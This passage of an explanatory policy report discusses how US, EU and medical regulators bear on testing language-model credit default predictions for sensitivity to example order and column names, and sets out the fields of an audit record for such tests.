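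The OCC ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure rather than to technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. By the same logic, a default probability that triggers an automatic loan refusal needs more testing than one that a loan officer consults. But the officer's review is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because an officer who sees a single probability of 4% cannot know that another ordering of the examples would have produced 9%. Showing the officer the range over several orderings would make the review more useful.

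It is unclear how firmly examiners will press these points. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that on 27 August 2026 the two agencies directed examiners to focus on material financial risks. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* contrasts this focus with concerns about process and documentation. A missing audit record is a documentation concern, so an examiner would probably have to connect it to possible losses before criticising the bank. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to scrap the limits because they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

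On 16 September 2026, the umbrella group for the state agencies that supervise about 79% of US banks gave examiners a set of questions, documents and risk tiers for inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Examiners may choose whether to use these materials, so, like the OCC framework, they guide inspections without setting a test that every bank must pass.

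### Europe, NIST and medicine

The European Union comes closest to imposing a binding duty. Article 15 of its AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The Act lists assessing an individual's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and a bank that builds its own scoring system on a general-purpose model would normally have to meet these requirements itself.

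A bank would struggle to call a system consistent if reordering its examples changed who got a loan, even though the Act does not mention row order or column names. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment, postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. It lists validity and reliability among the characteristics of a trustworthy system and defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances. Presentation is one such circumstance, although the framework does not mention it specifically. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) describes a version for financial services, which includes a questionnaire on how far a firm has adopted AI and a matrix that matches risks to controls. A bank could list prompt sensitivity in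 that matrix as a risk and the audit as its control.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance proposing a framework for assessing the credibility of AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The framework would not apply to a hospital that uses ChatGPT to score its own patients. A company first defines the question and exactly how the model will help answer it. It then rates the risk by how much the decision depends on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be, and plans tests suited to that risk. If a language model alone decided which trial patients could go home without monitoring, a plan that didn't test prompt sensitivity would be hard to defend.

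Clinical researchers also follow reporting standards, such as the 2024 TRIPOD+AI checklist for prediction models and its 2025 counterpart for language models, TRIPOD-LLM. These standards cover what a paper should disclose but don't set tests for a model to pass. Under TRIPOD-LLM, papers should include details of the prompts, so other researchers can at least try a different wording.

| Regime | Force | Reordering and renaming tests |
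|---|---|---|
| US interagency guidance, April 2026 | Not enforceable, and excludes generative AI | Absent |
| OCC examiner framework | Not binding on banks | Implied for consequential uses |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding once it applies | Implied for reordering |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Implied |
| FDA draft framework | Recommendations | Implied where the risk is high |
| TRIPOD+AI and TRIPOD-LLM | Reporting standards | Absent |

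A renaming test is harder to derive from any of these regimes than a reordering test, because a rule that predictions must stay the same when names are replaced with neutral ones would penalise a model for using prior knowledge.

### Whether to make the tests compulsory

The best argument for a mandate is fairness to applicants. Two people with identical records should get the same probability of default, but they may not if the bank's database exports its past loans in a different order between their applications, and neither of them can find out. The bank has little reason to check if a bad result would only create work. The tests also take few resources, and the bank can run them without waiting for loans to default.

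A common format would also let an examiner compare banks. In a response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body, the company Certavixx Technologies calls the lack of a standard, time-stamped evidence record a risk in itself. It also warns that systems outside the US guidance may end up with no single department responsible for them. The company has a commercial interest in such records, but its warning about responsibility is plausible for a language model that one team buys, another prompts and a third relies on.

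Critics of a mandate can point out that a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date and would waste effort on methods, such as linear regression, that are sure to pass. A bank could pass a reordering test by sorting its rows before every prompt. A legal pass mark might also steer banks toward consistent but inaccurate models, or make a risky system look officially approved.

These objections are stronger against compulsory pass marks than against compulsory measurement. A regulator could require banks to measure and record sensitivity to row order, column order and format when a language model's direct predictions affect individual applicants, and let each bank justify its own tolerance. A bank that sorted its rows would then have to report the sorting rule and could test another one. The people deciding whether to use the predictions would see how unstable they are, although measuring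 this would not make the predictions accurate. Small banks might need a shorter version of the test.

### The audit record

A validator who was not involved in the audit should be able to repeat it from the record, or at least check its conclusions. For the bank's default model, that calls for the following entries:

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision the probability informs, and uses the bank has ruled out |
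| People | Who owns the model, who ran the audit, who approved it, and whether they are independent of each other |
| Model | Supplier, exact version, settings, caching, and the dates of every run |
| Prompt | Full text, column headings, example rows in order, and random seeds |
| Data | Source, period, number of loans, exclusions, and reasons to believe the model has not seen them |
| Accuracy | Results for the model and the baselines on held-out loans, including calibration |
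| Tolerances | The limits, the reasons for them, and the date someone set them |
| Changes | Every change tried, with the altered prompts, raw answers and noise floor |
| Verdict | Pass, fail or inconclusive for each limit, with the uncertainty |
| Follow-up | Remedies, remaining weaknesses, and events that trigger a new audit |

Dating the tolerances lets a validator confirm that the bank set them before seeing any results. The record should also list abandoned prompts and formats, so the validator can judge how much of the reported steadiness was luck.

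Raw answers are worth keeping even when the bank has saved every prompt, because once a supplier withdraws a model, nobody can rerun the audit and the answers are the only evidence left. They also let a validator recalculate the results with a stricter tolerance.

The stored prompts may contain the income and repayment history of real applicants, so the record is sensitive. Morrison Foerster includes prompts, outputs and logs among the new data a bank may need to govern, and lists retention and deletion among the privacy questions. The bank can replace names and account numbers with codes before the audit begins, provided it does the same in live use. If it removes them afterwards, the saved prompts will no longer match what the model received.
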